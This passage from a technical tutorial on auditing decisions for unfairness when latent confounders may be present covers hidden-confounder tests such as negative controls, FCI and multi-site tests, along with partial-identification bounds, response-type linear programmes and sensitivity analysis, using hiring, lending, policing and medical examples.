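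The prosecutors also used information that the dataset lacks, such as forensic evidence. A missing factor as informative as criminal history would not reverse the sign of either estimate. One as informative as the alleged offences could reverse the race estimate, but that estimate is so close to zero that a change of sign means little. More seriously, a missing factor as strong as everything recorded apart from the offences could hide a race effect of more than 13 points. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race and gender had limited effects on charging. Their conclusion is reasonable if no missing factor is that strong, but this cannot be checked with the data.

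The two papers measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Knox and colleagues count force as discriminatory if the stop that led to it would not have happened to a white person. Gaebler and colleagues exclude the arrest and measure only the discrimination that the prosecutor adds. Their estimate can be near zero even when the system as a whole treats groups very differently. Prosecutors in the county charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly the same rate, yet 464 of the 748 people charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

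Knox and colleagues have the stronger case on the use of force itself. The officer who makes the stop usually also decides whether to use force, and the same suspicion can drive both decisions without being recorded. Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination is hard to measure when one person makes both decisions, and name police use of force as an example.

The analyst needs data on people whom officers did not stop, so more data on stops would not help. Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, adding the numbers of minority and white civilians the police encountered is enough to identify the average effect of race over all encounters. Where circumstances matter, each set of circumstances needs its own counts. For traffic stops, they propose getting the counts from highway cameras and matching number plates to police records. The analyst would still have to assume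 that no hidden cause links race to the outcome, but the cameras would capture most of what an officer can see before deciding to pull a car over.

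## Checking the data for signs of a latent confounder

Data can sometimes reveal a latent confounder, but a single dataset can never rule one out, as Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) point out in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*. The first employer from the worked example, which hires on unrecorded experience alone, shows why. An analyst who sees only gender, strength and the decision finds these shares:

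| | Strong, hired | Strong, rejected | Not strong, hired | Not strong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Men | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

A second employer could have no hidden common cause and still produce exactly the same table. Suppose half the women and three quarters of the men who apply there are strong. The managers consider only gender and strength, and otherwise decide by chance. They hire 80% of strong women, 60% of strong men and 20% of everyone else. The direct effect of being male on the chance of being hired is zero at the first employer and minus ten percentage points at the second, but we could not tell the two employers apart by adding more rows to the table.

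The same construction works for any table of gender, strength and decisions. A model that randomly assigns strength at the rates recorded for each gender, and decisions at the rates recorded for each combination of gender and strength, has no confounding and fits the table perfectly. Such data therefore cannot refute ignorability alone, only ignorability combined with a further assumption, such as that an arrow is missing from the graph or that the attribute cannot have affected some variable. A failed check shows that the combination is false, but usually not which part of it.

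### Independences implied by the graph

The easiest tests come from arrows missing from the graph. The hiring graph has no arrow between number of children ($D$) and strength ($M$), so it implies the two are independent among applicants with the same gender and qualifications. To test this, the analyst compares the share of strong applicants among those with and without children in each such group.

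This check can catch a hidden cause of two mediators. In the earlier example of the unrecorded health condition, 32% of childless women were strong, compared with 68% of women with children. With only 50 women in each group, that gap is almost four standard errors.

An arrow from $D$ to $M$ would produce the same gap without any confounder. The usual formula could then still be valid, but for a different effect that includes the path from gender through children and strength as unfair. Either way, the analyst has to redraw the graph. The graph also implies that gender and qualifications are independent, but a violation of that independence matters less.

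Independence tests can't check any pair that includes the outcome, because all the other variables have arrows to the outcome and so the graph implies no independence that involves it. Graphs with hidden variables can also imply inequalities, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) tests one. In 1973 Berkeley admitted 44.2% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. The original analysis compared men and women within departments. The statistician William Kruskal objected that something like state of residence might influence both the choice of department and the admission decision.

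Bhadane and colleagues allow for such a factor and assume that sex shares no hidden cause with anything. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department $d$,

$$P(d,\ \text{admitted} \mid \text{women}) + P(d,\ \text{rejected} \mid \text{men}) \le 1,$$

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. They drew a million sets of proportions consistent with the records of the six largest departments, and none violated the inequalities. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is undecidable from these data.

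The conclusion is right, but these data could not have violated the inequality. Its left side cannot exceed the share of women who applied to the department plus the share of men who did, and in the six-department data that total is never more than about 44%. The inequality is useful only when one value of the mediator is very common.

### Causal discovery with hidden variables

An analyst who doesn't trust any particular graph can try to learn one from the data. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes the edge between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others, then infers directions from the remaining pattern. *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2025) explains the marks on the edges: $X \to Z$ means $X$ causes $Z$, $X \leftrightarrow Z$ means the two have a latent common cause, and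 a circle at one end means the graphs compatible with the data have different marks there.

Suppose the first employer's file also records how lenient each interviewer is, and that the firm assigns interviewers at random. FCI would then reason as follows:

1. Gender is related to strength but not to hiring, since managers hire half of each sex. If strength affected hiring, gender's influence on strength would carry over to hiring. So strength does not cause hiring.
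2. Leniency is related to hiring but not to strength. If hiring affected strength, leniency would be related to strength too. So hiring does not cause strength.
3. Strength and hiring are nevertheless associated, so they must have a hidden common cause, and FCI draws strength $\leftrightarrow$ hiring.

This correctly detects the missing variable, experience. But the second employer from the earlier worked example hires on experience and gives every man a bonus of eight points. Gender is then related to hiring, so step 1 no longer applies and FCI leaves a circle at the strength end of the edge. FCI therefore detects the hidden cause only at the employer that does not discriminate. More generally, whenever one variable causes another, FCI cannot tell whether they also share a latent confounder, according to *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023).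 A missing double-headed edge is therefore no evidence that the pair is unconfounded.

FCI also needs two assumptions, both stated in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025). The Markov property means that every independence implied by the graph appears in the data. Faithfulness means that the data contain no other independences, such as those that arise when two effects cancel exactly. Faithfulness is doubtful in fairness work. For example, an employer who fills a quota so that equal shares of men and women get jobs makes gender independent of hiring, regardless of what influences the individual decisions.

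Two fairness papers from 2026 show how unstable the results can be. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used records of 299 heart failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. FCI recovered 7 of the 27 connections in a graph drawn with a medical expert, and added 4 that the expert's graph lacked. The estimated direct effect of gender was −6.88% under the expert's graph and +3.17% under FCI's, but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign means little. The 20 missed connections matter more, although the expert's graph relies on a single expert and contains cycles.

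*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three discovery algorithms to the Adult income data. The PC algorithm, which assumes no hidden common causes, found a direct effect of sex on salary and several indirect ones. GES also found a direct path from sex, but no directed path from race. FCI found a fully directed path only from marital status, leaving sex, race and age unresolved. An auditor who had run only GES might have reported that race does not affect salary.

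### Negative controls

A negative control is a variable that the attribute should not affect but that the suspected confounder does. If the variable still differs between groups with the same recorded covariates, something unrecorded also differs between them. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) sets out the test for a control outcome $Z$ and recorded covariates $L$:

$$P(Z \mid A=1, L) = P(Z \mid A=0, L).$$

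In fairness work, it is hard to find a variable that the attribute does not affect, because race and sex influence almost everything in a person's file from birth onwards. The search is easier if the attribute is race as an official perceives it at a particular moment, because that perception cannot change what came earlier. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of economists, who use the same logic when they look for an "effect" of a law before its introduction. But an earlier loan decision by another bank would be a poor control, since that bank's staff may also have reacted to the applicant's race.

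Mortgage lending offers a better example of a negative control. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) names cash reserves as a variable that lenders may use but researchers may lack. Including reserves could shrink an estimated race effect, remove it or reverse its sign. Many lenders run applications through automated underwriting software that is not given the applicant's race. If the software uses cash reserves, its recommendation can serve as the negative control.

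Suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with the same recorded credit score, debts and loan size. 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants have substantial reserves. The software recommends approval for 95% of those with reserves and 70% of those without. Loan officers deny 10% of applicants with reserves and 30% of those without, regardless of race.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
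|---|---|---|
| Software recommends approval | 90% | 85% |
| Officers deny the loan | 14% | 18% |

The auditor sees only the percentages in the table. The four-point gap in denials looks like discrimination. But the software's recommendations also differ by five points, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.015 .$$

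The difference is 3.4 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples. The check fails, so the auditor can't attribute the four points to race.

The auditor also cannot conclude that the officers did not discriminate. Officers at another lender might ignore reserves and deny 14% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants. The table would look the same, although the whole gap would be discrimination. The failed check shows that an unrecorded factor differs by race and affects the software's recommendations, but not that it affects the officers' decisions. The check could also fail because officers help white applicants document their savings. Race would then affect the information that the software receives, and the recommendation would no longer be a valid control.

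Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used recommendations from race-blind underwriting systems to check mortgage data for missing risk factors. Recorded risk factors explained most of the racial disparity in denials, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. The recommendations showed that the researchers' data lacked some risk factors, which explained at least part of the remaining gap.

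A pass may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference. With 100 applicants in each group instead of 1,000, the same five-point difference would be about one standard error, and the auditor would miss it roughly four times in five. A pass also does not rule out a confounder that has no effect on the control, such as the impression an applicant makes on the officer in person.

*The Emergency-Care Consequences of Disrupted Prevention* (2025), a health study, illustrates both limits. Its negative-control test passed easily, with an F statistic of 0.68 and a p-value of 0.594. The paper includes some evidence that the test had power, and a caveat that a pass does not rule out problems these controls fail to capture. But the test had only 7 denominator degrees of freedom, so F would have had to exceed about 4.3 for the test to fail, which only a large violation would have caused.

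### Comparing one estimate with another

If the assumed graph implies that either of two sets of covariates is sufficient for adjustment, both should give the same estimate apart from sampling error. The analyst estimates the effect with each set and tests the difference, resampling the data because both estimates come from the same people. A significant difference means at least one of the sets is insufficient.

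The comparison works only for adjustment sets that the analyst believed sufficient beforehand. Adding a true confounder should change the estimate, as adding gender did in Nabi and Shpitser's data on prior convictions. Adding a mediator also changes the estimate, because adjusting for a mediator blocks part of the effect.

Agreement between estimates that adjust for different variables is weak evidence that there is no latent confounder. At the first employer, an analyst could add eye colour, birth month and distance from the office to the adjustment, and the estimated direct effect would stay at minus ten points. Every estimate would be equally wrong because none adjusts for experience. Karlsson and Krijthe say in their 2022 paper that it is unclear when this kind of robustness implies an absence of confounding.

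Randomised evidence is a stronger standard of comparison. In an audit study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a randomly assigned signal of race or sex, usually the name. Because the signal is random, no hidden cause can link it to the rest of the application. The analyst estimates the direct effect of the attribute from the employer's records and checks whether the estimate agrees with the experiment.

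The two estimates are comparable only if they concern the same decision, at similar employers and in the same period. This is hard to achieve, because a study with written applications measures invitations to interview, while company records often measure hires. If managers discriminate at the interview, the estimates will differ even without confounding. Fictitious applicants may also have qualifications that are rare among real applicants. A disagreement therefore shows either that the records are confounded or that the effect differs between the two settings.

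Agreement with an experiment supports only the estimate of the direct effect at the stage the experiment covers. Changing the name on an application does not change the applicant's strength or number of children, so an audit study cannot check effects that run through those mediators. The same limit applies to experiments on software. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which researchers varied the race and credit score on real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. This establishes a direct effect of race on the recommendations without assuming ignorability, but it does not show how race had affected the rest of the application.

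### Several sites or periods

Data from many sites can reveal a confounder that would be undetectable at any one of them. Suppose a company has branches in many towns, and experience of physical work is more common in some towns than in others. An analyst uses an applicant's gender, qualifications and strength to predict whether a branch will hire her. If no hidden cause links strength to hiring, knowing the strength of a second applicant to the same branch should not improve the prediction. If experience affects both strength and hiring, it will, because a strong second applicant suggests that experience is common in that town, which makes the first applicant more likely to have it and get the job.

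Karlsson and Krijthe turn this into a test of the independence

$$T_j \perp Y_i \mid T_i, X_i, X_j ,$$

for two people $i$ and $j$ at the same site. Here $T$ is the suspected cause (strength), $Y$ is the outcome, and $X$ contains the recorded common causes of both. The test requires either the distribution of the hidden variable or the process that determines $T$ to vary between sites. It also requires the processes behind different variables to vary independently of one another. If branches with heavier work attract stronger applicants and also have more vacancies to fill, the test can fail without any confounder.

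In Karlsson and Krijthe's simulations, which used a 5% significance level and 50 or 500 repetitions per setting, the test detected confounding more often when the confounder was stronger or there were more sites. They also used data on twin births in the United States, with states as sites, and generated the causes and outcomes themselves so that they knew the truth. Confounding was harder to detect in these data when they adjusted for more recorded covariates. Passing the test does not rule out hidden confounding, because the test missed many cases in the simulations when the confounder was weak or there were few sites. Karlsson and Krijthe argue that passing does rule it out, because dependence between the processes can cause false alarms but not misses. Their argument would hold with unlimited data.

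A later method, from *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025), fits one regression for the suspected cause and another for the outcome at each site, then tests whether their coefficients vary together across sites. Over 250 repetitions on data built from the twin births, it detected confounding more often than the 2022 method and kept false alarms below 5% when all the confounders were recorded. But false alarms rose above 5% in simulations where the regressions had the wrong form, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. Even with the right form, a rejection means only that there is hidden confounding, that the processes behind the cause and the outcome don't vary independently across sites, or both.

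Periods can replace sites, but a firm with ten annual intakes has only ten periods. A new personnel director may also change recruitment and selection in the same year, which would violate the assumption that the two vary independently.

### A test for a single dataset

*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that works with data from a single site and without a negative control. It fits the outcome to the recorded variables twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on people with extreme recorded values. A significant difference between the two fits counts as evidence of a hidden confounder. The test assumes that the confounder's influence is simply added to that of the recorded variables.

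Chen and colleagues evaluated it on data built from the twin births, with 1,000 observations and 30 repetitions per setting. It raised no false alarms, though zero in 30 repetitions is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. It detected confounders with a strength of 1 or more on their scale over 95% of the time. The test statistic was higher for a confounded dataset than for an unconfounded one 98% of the time at strength 0.5, but only 51% of the time at strength 0.25, about what chance would give.

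The argument from the two employers still holds despite these results, because the weights make no difference when a model is flexible enough to match the average outcome for every type of record. The table of gender and strength contains only four hiring rates, and a model with four free parameters reproduces them under any weighting, for both employers. The test detects relationships that the chosen model cannot fit. A confounder may create such a relationship, but an unconfounded relationship can also have a shape the model cannot fit. In the same experiments, an older method that assumes straight lines raised many false alarms on curved but unconfounded data.

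### Acting on the result

An analyst should choose the checks, and the thresholds for failing them, before seeing any estimates. If every assumption holds, six independent checks at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, so the thresholds should be stricter when there are several checks. Each check should concern an assumption that the estimate needs, so an audit of a classifier's predictions, for example, can skip the checks for hidden causes of the outcome.

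If a check fails, the analyst should drop the point estimate unless there is separate evidence against the check's additional assumption. The analyst chose that assumption because it seemed safer than ignorability, and should not reject it just to keep the estimate. Zanna and colleagues argue that "unresolved" is a legitimate finding for a fairness audit, and that an analyst who fails to establish unfairness under one causal model should not claim that the system is fair.

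Even if every check passes, the point estimate still depends on ignorability. The analyst can report it under that assumption, but concluding that the decisions are fair or unfair requires bounds on the effect that allow for confounders the checks could have missed.

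## Bounding unfairness with no limit on the confounder's strength

An analyst who cannot rule out a latent confounder can still work out the range of unfairness consistent with the data. This approach, called partial identification, gives an interval, whereas assuming ignorability would give a single number. The most cautious intervals come from placing no limit on the confounder's strength, which makes them hard to dispute but often too wide to be useful.

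### A hidden cause of the attribute and the decision

In an earlier example, family wealth was a hidden cause of both political belief, the sensitive attribute, and hiring. Suppose half the candidates are conservative ($A=1$), and an employer hires 60% of them and 40% of the liberals. The analyst wants to know the total effect of belief, $P(Y(1)=1)-P(Y(0)=1)$, where $Y(a)$ is the decision a candidate would get with belief $a$.

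The records show how the conservatives fared as conservatives, but not how the liberals would have fared as conservatives. The employer might have hired all of those liberals or none of them, so

$$0.5\times 0.6 + 0.5\times 0 \;\le\; P(Y(1)=1) \;\le\; 0.5\times 0.6 + 0.5\times 1,$$

which is a range from 0.3 to 0.8. By the same reasoning, $P(Y(0)=1)$ lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The effect is therefore at least $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ and at most $0.8-0.2=0.6$.

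The upper limit is the share of candidates who are either hired conservatives or rejected liberals, because favouritism towards conservatives may explain all of their results. The other 40% are rejected conservatives and hired liberals, so the lower limit is −0.4. Every candidate belongs to one of these two groups, so the interval always has a width of 1. It also always contains zero, because neither share can be negative. The bounds can therefore rule out very large effects but can never establish that an effect exists. Even if an employer hired every conservative and no liberals, the interval would run from 0 to 1, because wealth alone might have decided every case.

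Neither a larger sample nor more covariates would narrow the interval. Within each group of candidates with the same covariates, the interval still has a width of 1, and averaging the limits over the groups gives −0.4 and 0.6 again. The data also can't show whether belief changes the decision for a given candidate, because the candidate's unobserved potential outcome could equal the observed one or differ from it. The share of candidates for whom belief changes the decision could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

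A classifier is easier to audit, because the analyst can compute its prediction for any record. Suppose a classifier uses only gender and strength, and hires strong men with probability 0.6, other men with 0.3, strong women with 0.2 and other women with 0.1. If gender and strength share a hidden cause, nobody knows how many of the women would have been strong had they been men. But the classifier would have hired between 30% and 60% of these women as men, however many would have been strong. If 40% of the women are strong, it hires 14% of them all, so the total effect of gender among the women is between 16 and 46 percentage points. This interval excludes zero without any assumption about the hidden cause.

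### Changing gender but not strength

Path-specific effects raise a harder problem. In the hiring example, $Y_\pi$ combines $D(1)$, a person's number of children as a man, with $M(0)$, the same person's strength as a woman. A hidden cause of both breaks the cross-world independence that the usual formula needs. *On Partial Identification of the Natural Indirect Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2017) derives bounds without assuming this independence.

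Hold qualifications fixed and let strength be either 1 (strong) or 0 (weak). Write $Y(1,m)$ for the decision if a person's gender were set to male, number of children followed from that, and strength were set by hand to $m$. The classifier can hire someone under $Y_\pi$ in two ways. Either the person would be weak as a woman and the classifier would hire them as a weak man, or the person would be strong as a woman and the classifier would hire them as a strong man. Hence

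$$P(Y_\pi=1)=\sum_m P\big(M(0)=m,\; Y(1,m)=1\big).$$

The women's records give the probability that $M(0)=m$. The men's records and the classifier together give $g(m)=P(Y(1,m)=1)$, which is the average prediction for men at strength $m$, taken over the men's numbers of children. No record gives the joint probability. But two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. And if their probabilities add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least the excess. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and applying them to each value of $m$ gives

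$$\sum_m \max\{0,\,P(M{=}m\mid A{=}0)+g(m)-1\}\;\le\;P(Y_\pi{=}1)\;\le\;\sum_m\min\{P(M{=}m\mid A{=}0),\,g(m)\}.$$

Suppose 40% of the women are strong, and the average predictions for men are $g(0)=0.3$ and $g(1)=0.6$. Then

$$\text{lower limit}=\max\{0,\,0.6+0.3-1\}+\max\{0,\,0.4+0.6-1\}=0,$$
$$\text{upper limit}=\min\{0.6,\,0.3\}+\min\{0.4,\,0.6\}=0.7 .$$

The classifier would hire nobody if the 60% who would be weak as women were all among the 70% it would reject as weak men, and the 40% who would be strong as women were exactly the 40% it would reject as strong men. The data don't rule this out. Assuming cross-world independence would give a single hiring rate, $0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.6=0.42$.

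In the earlier example of the unrecorded health condition, the correct answer was 25% and the usual formula gave 16%. These bounds run from 0 to 50%, so they contain the correct answer but are too wide to be very informative.

The other potential outcome doesn't need bounds. If gender is as good as random given qualifications, $P(Y_0=1)$ is the rate at which the classifier hires women. With a rate of 14%, the unfair effect lies between −14 and +56 percentage points.

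The interval narrows when nearly everyone has the same value of the mediator. If only 5% of the women were strong, the limits would be 0.25 and 0.35, and a classifier that hired 14% of women would have an unfair effect of at least 11 percentage points. The interval widens quickly as the mediator takes more values. With ten equally common levels of strength and average predictions between 0.3 and 0.6 at each, every minimum in the upper limit is 0.1 and every maximum in the lower limit is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. The theorem covers any discrete mediator, but in practice it is useful mainly for those with few values. Recorded covariates can help narrow the interval, because the analyst can compute the limits within each group and average them.

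The bounds also allow hidden confounding only between certain variables. The attribute must still be as good as random given the covariates, and positivity must hold for the mediator. In the graph that Miles and colleagues use, the attribute affects a recorded variable $R$ (number of children, in the hiring example), which can affect both the mediator and the outcome. A hidden variable may influence both $R$ and the outcome with any strength. But if the outcome is a recorded decision, no hidden variable may influence both the mediator and the outcome, which rules out the unrecorded work experience in the earlier worked example. An audit of predictions meets this condition automatically, and it remains valid even if a hidden variable influences both $R$ and the mediator. Chikahara and colleagues build the bounds into a training penalty.

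*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. It examines 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria who started on one of two drug combinations, and how much of the difference in treatment failure occurs through adherence, or how reliably patients took the drugs. Side effects complicate the analysis because the drugs cause them and they influence adherence. When the analysis assumed cross-world independence and ignored side effects, the estimated effect through adherence was very small, negative and statistically significant. Assuming instead that side effects and adherence do not interact gave a significant positive effect. Without cross-world independence, the intervals were wide and included zero regardless of how the analysis handled side effects.

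Miles and colleagues also give bounds for analysts who still assume mutually independent noise terms but face a recanting witness. The only unknown in that case is the joint distribution of $R(0)$ and $R(1)$. These bounds account for that unknown but not for hidden confounding, and they were narrower in the HIV data.

### Response types and linear programming

A more general method works for any graph of categorical variables. It uses the fact that a hidden variable can influence a decision only by changing how the decision responds to its recorded causes. If belief is the only recorded cause of hiring, there are four possible responses: the employer would never hire the candidate, hire them only if they were conservative, hire them only if they were liberal, or hire them either way. However many levels of family wealth there are, each puts a candidate into one of these four types.

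The unknowns are then the shares of candidates with each combination of belief and type, eight in all. The data constrain some sums of these shares. For example, hired conservatives make up 30% of the candidates, so the shares of conservatives of the types "only as a conservative" and "either way" must add up to 0.3. The total effect is the share of the type "only as a conservative" minus the share of "only as a liberal". Finding its smallest and largest possible values is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. A computer can solve it exactly, and here the bounds are again −0.4 and 0.6.

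The probability that belief changes the decision is the sum of those two shares rather than their difference, and it can again be anything from 0 to 1. If the analyst rules out confounding, each of the four types must be as common among conservatives as among liberals, and the average effect becomes exactly 0.2. The share of candidates affected still ranges from 0.2 to 1. This range comes only from the missing joint distribution, as do many of the narrow intervals in the fairness literature.

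*PC-Fairness*, by Wu and colleagues, extends this approach, which Balke and Pearl developed in the 1990s, to effects along chosen pathways and for people with given records. The method assumes that the graph is known, but makes no assumption about hidden confounders or the form of the equations. The resulting intervals are the tightest possible, because the response types represent every causal model that fits the graph. The analyst judges a decision using a chosen tolerance, which the paper sets at 0.1. The decision is fair if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and unfair if the whole interval lies beyond one of these limits. Otherwise the data cannot determine whether the decision is fair.

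In a test on synthetic data with four binary variables and a hidden confounder with 100 possible values, the method's interval contained the true effect for each of four groups of people with identical records within each group. But all four intervals had a width of exactly 1 and included zero, so none led to a verdict on fairness. One ran from −0.455 to 0.545, for a true effect of 0.151. An interval has a width of 1 when the data reveal one potential outcome for a group and leave the other completely unconstrained. This width also implies that the hidden variable influenced the decision, which could happen when a manager decides but not when the decision comes from a classifier that sees only the file.

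The more impressive results come from a second synthetic dataset, which has no hidden confounder. Wu and colleagues compared their programme with two earlier methods, both of which assume that there is none. The method for counterfactual fairness comes from *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, by three of the same researchers (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019). The first row below shows an average effect along chosen pathways, and the others show total effects for groups with identical records.

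| | True effect | Earlier bounds | Linear programme | Verdict from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.179 | −0.261 to 0.266 | 0.177 to 0.184 | Unfair |
| Group 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 | Undetermined |
| Group 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 | Fair |
| Group 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 | Unfair |
| Group 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 | Undetermined |

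The earlier methods leave all five cases undetermined, and the programme settles three of them. This is a gain, but it concerns only what the joint distribution leaves open. The same limit applies to the comparison on the Adult income data, where the programme changed the verdict for one of eight groups and its intervals were between 0.04 and 0.27 wide. Widths like these depend on there being no hidden confounding, which is doubtful given how the Adult records were selected.

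The computation needed to find the bounds grows quickly with the number of causes. A binary decision has 4 response types with one binary cause, 256 with three, and more than four billion with five. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the lack of identification, such as those a hidden confounder affects, need response types.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) proposes another algorithm, which bounds any counterfactual fairness measure from categorical data, again without strong assumptions such as linearity. A better algorithm may handle larger problems, but it cannot make the intervals narrower than the tightest bounds that are valid under the same assumptions.

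### Repairing a classifier with worst-case bounds

Bounds can also help correct a classifier after training, which is called post-processing. Wu and colleagues sketch this approach but leave it to future research. A second step would randomly change some of the classifier's predictions, with probabilities that depend on the record. The analyst would choose these probabilities to keep the predictions accurate while reducing the largest unfair effect that any compatible causal model allows.

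With unlimited confounding, this repair would remove much of what the classifier has learned. Suppose gender and number of children share a hidden cause, and the analyst requires an unfair effect of at most 0.05 for every woman in the worst case. Nobody knows how many children a given woman would have had as a man, so the prediction for a man with her qualifications and strength must stay within 0.05 of hers for every possible number of children. The hiring probabilities of two such men who differ only in their number of children can then be at most 0.1 apart. The repaired classifier therefore hardly uses the number of children, and deleting it from the inputs would have nearly the same effect.

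Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, make a similar repair for analysts who do not know the full graph. Algorithms that learn a graph from data often cannot determine which way an arrow points. Their method, CF-ICG, therefore sorts the variables into those that the sensitive attribute definitely affects, those it definitely does not affect, and those it may affect. It computes the counterfactual prediction for each possible set of affected variables and takes the largest and smallest results as bounds. It then searches for the most accurate adjustment to the predictions that keeps both bounds within a chosen distance (0.05 by default) of the prediction people actually get.

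On synthetic data with 20 variables, the intervals for four groups all contained the true effect. They were 0.26 to 0.30 wide, and one excluded zero. On the Adult data, CF-ICG lowered the measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043, while accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, unfairness fell from 0.232 to 0.048 and accuracy from 68.3% to 65.2%.

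These intervals are narrow partly because CF-ICG assumes there are no latent confounders. Every graph it considers contains only recorded variables, and by default it learns the graph with the PC algorithm, which makes the same assumption. If parental wealth influenced both neighbourhood and the race on someone's record, the correct graph would not be among the candidates. The intervals therefore account for uncertainty about the direction of arrows, but not about missing variables. The unfairness scores on real data have the same limitation, because calculating them required a true graph, which Su and colleagues generated at random from the graph that the PC algorithm had learned.

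### Data from before a treatment existed

More covariates could not narrow the interval for political belief, but a different kind of data can greatly narrow some intervals. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) studies how doctors allocate a new treatment. It compares racial groups by the "treatment rate among the needy", the share who get the treatment among patients who would suffer a bad outcome, such as death, without it. This measure does not depend on what would have happened if a patient had been of another race, so hidden causes of race do not affect it. The confounders that matter are signs of risk that doctors noticed but did not record.

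Once a patient has taken a drug, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Byun and colleagues therefore estimate untreated risk from the period before the drug was available. From the later period, they need to know only who got the drug. This requires two main assumptions. Patients with the same recorded characteristics must face the same untreated risk in both periods, and within each racial group, the needy patients must have the same mix of these characteristics in both periods. For an infectious disease, a new variant or a vaccination campaign missing from the records could violate the first assumption.

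For patients with characteristics $x$, let $r$ be the share who would die untreated, estimated from the earlier period, and $t$ the share who get the drug in the later one. The analyst knows how common need and treatment are, but not how often they coincide, which is the same problem as with $M(0)$ and $Y(1,m)$. The same inequality therefore gives

$$\frac{\max\{0,\;t+r-1\}}{r}\;\le\;P(\text{treated}\mid\text{needy},\,x)\;\le\;\frac{\min\{t,\;r\}}{r}.$$

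Byun and colleagues give the example of 100 patients, of whom 90 would die untreated and 50 get the drug. Even if doctors gave it to all 10 patients who did not need it, the other 40 doses must have gone to patients who did. The treatment rate among patients who needed the drug is therefore between 44% (40/90) and 56% (50/90).

The final step averages these limits over the characteristics of needy patients, and here covariates help. Suppose 30% of all patients would die untreated and 30% get the drug. From these figures alone, the treatment rate among the needy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Now suppose the records show that a fifth of the patients are old, of whom 90% would die untreated and 70% get the drug. Among the rest, 15% would die untreated and 20% get the drug. The treatment rate among needy old patients must then be between 67% and 78%, while the rate among needy younger patients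 could be anything. Old patients make up 60% of the needy, so the overall rate is between 40% and 87%. The interval shrinks because the analyst applies the maximum and minimum within each age group before averaging. Splitting the candidates into groups changed nothing for political belief because those limits contained no maximum or minimum.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, using data on eligible outpatients from a US database of about 7.1 million confirmed cases at 76 centres. With no limit on confounding, the bounds were useless because they allowed anything from none to all of the needy patients to have received the drug. Patients were more likely to get Paxlovid than to die without it, so all the needy patients might have received it. Deaths were also so rare that perhaps none of the needy patients did.

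The intervals for the racial groups separated only after Byun and colleagues limited the confounding. They assumed that, among patients with the same records, the chances of getting Paxlovid differed by no more than a given factor between those who would die untreated and those who would survive. Needy Black patients then had a lower treatment rate than needy White patients for factors up to 1.11, and a lower rate than needy Asian patients for factors up to 1.21. For comparison, having diabetes changed a patient's estimated chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. The margin for the comparison with White patients is thin, because the two groups' intervals could overlap if doctors were 12% more likely to prescribe Paxlovid to patients whose frailty they could see but did not record.

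## Bounding unfairness for a confounder of limited strength

Assuming a limit on how strong a latent confounder may be gives much narrower intervals than the assumption-free ones. This assumption is called a sensitivity model, and studying how the conclusion changes with the limit is called sensitivity analysis. The approach dates from the 1950s, when some scientists suggested that a hidden trait might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain this the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

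According to *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025), the result can be either the range of effects that a confounder of a given strength allows or the strength a confounder would need to explain an effect away.

### A correction from two numbers

The simplest version, which *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children’s Educational Attainment?* applies to family data, carries over directly to hiring. Let $H$ be something each applicant either has or lacks, such as the unrecorded work experience in the earlier example. The bias in the estimated direct effect of gender is

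$$B = \gamma\lambda .$$

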